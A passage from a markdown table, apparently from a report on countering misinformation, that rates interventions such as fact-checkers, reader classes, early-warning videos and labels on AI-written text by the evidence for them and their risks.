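| Fact-checkers | Measured elsewhere | Measured elsewhere | Measured elsewhere | Plausible | Low if they are independent of government |
| New reliable articles | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible, with some evidence from chatbots | Very low |
| Repeated classes for readers | Measured elsewhere | Measured elsewhere | Measured elsewhere | Plausible | Governments could use lessons against critics |
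| Early-warning videos | Measured elsewhere | Measured elsewhere | Measured elsewhere | Plausible | Low, with some risk of general distrust |
| Labels on AI-written text | Measured elsewhere, no effect found | Measured on unfamiliar policies, no effect found | Measured elsewhere, no effect found | Weak | A burden on honest users of AI |
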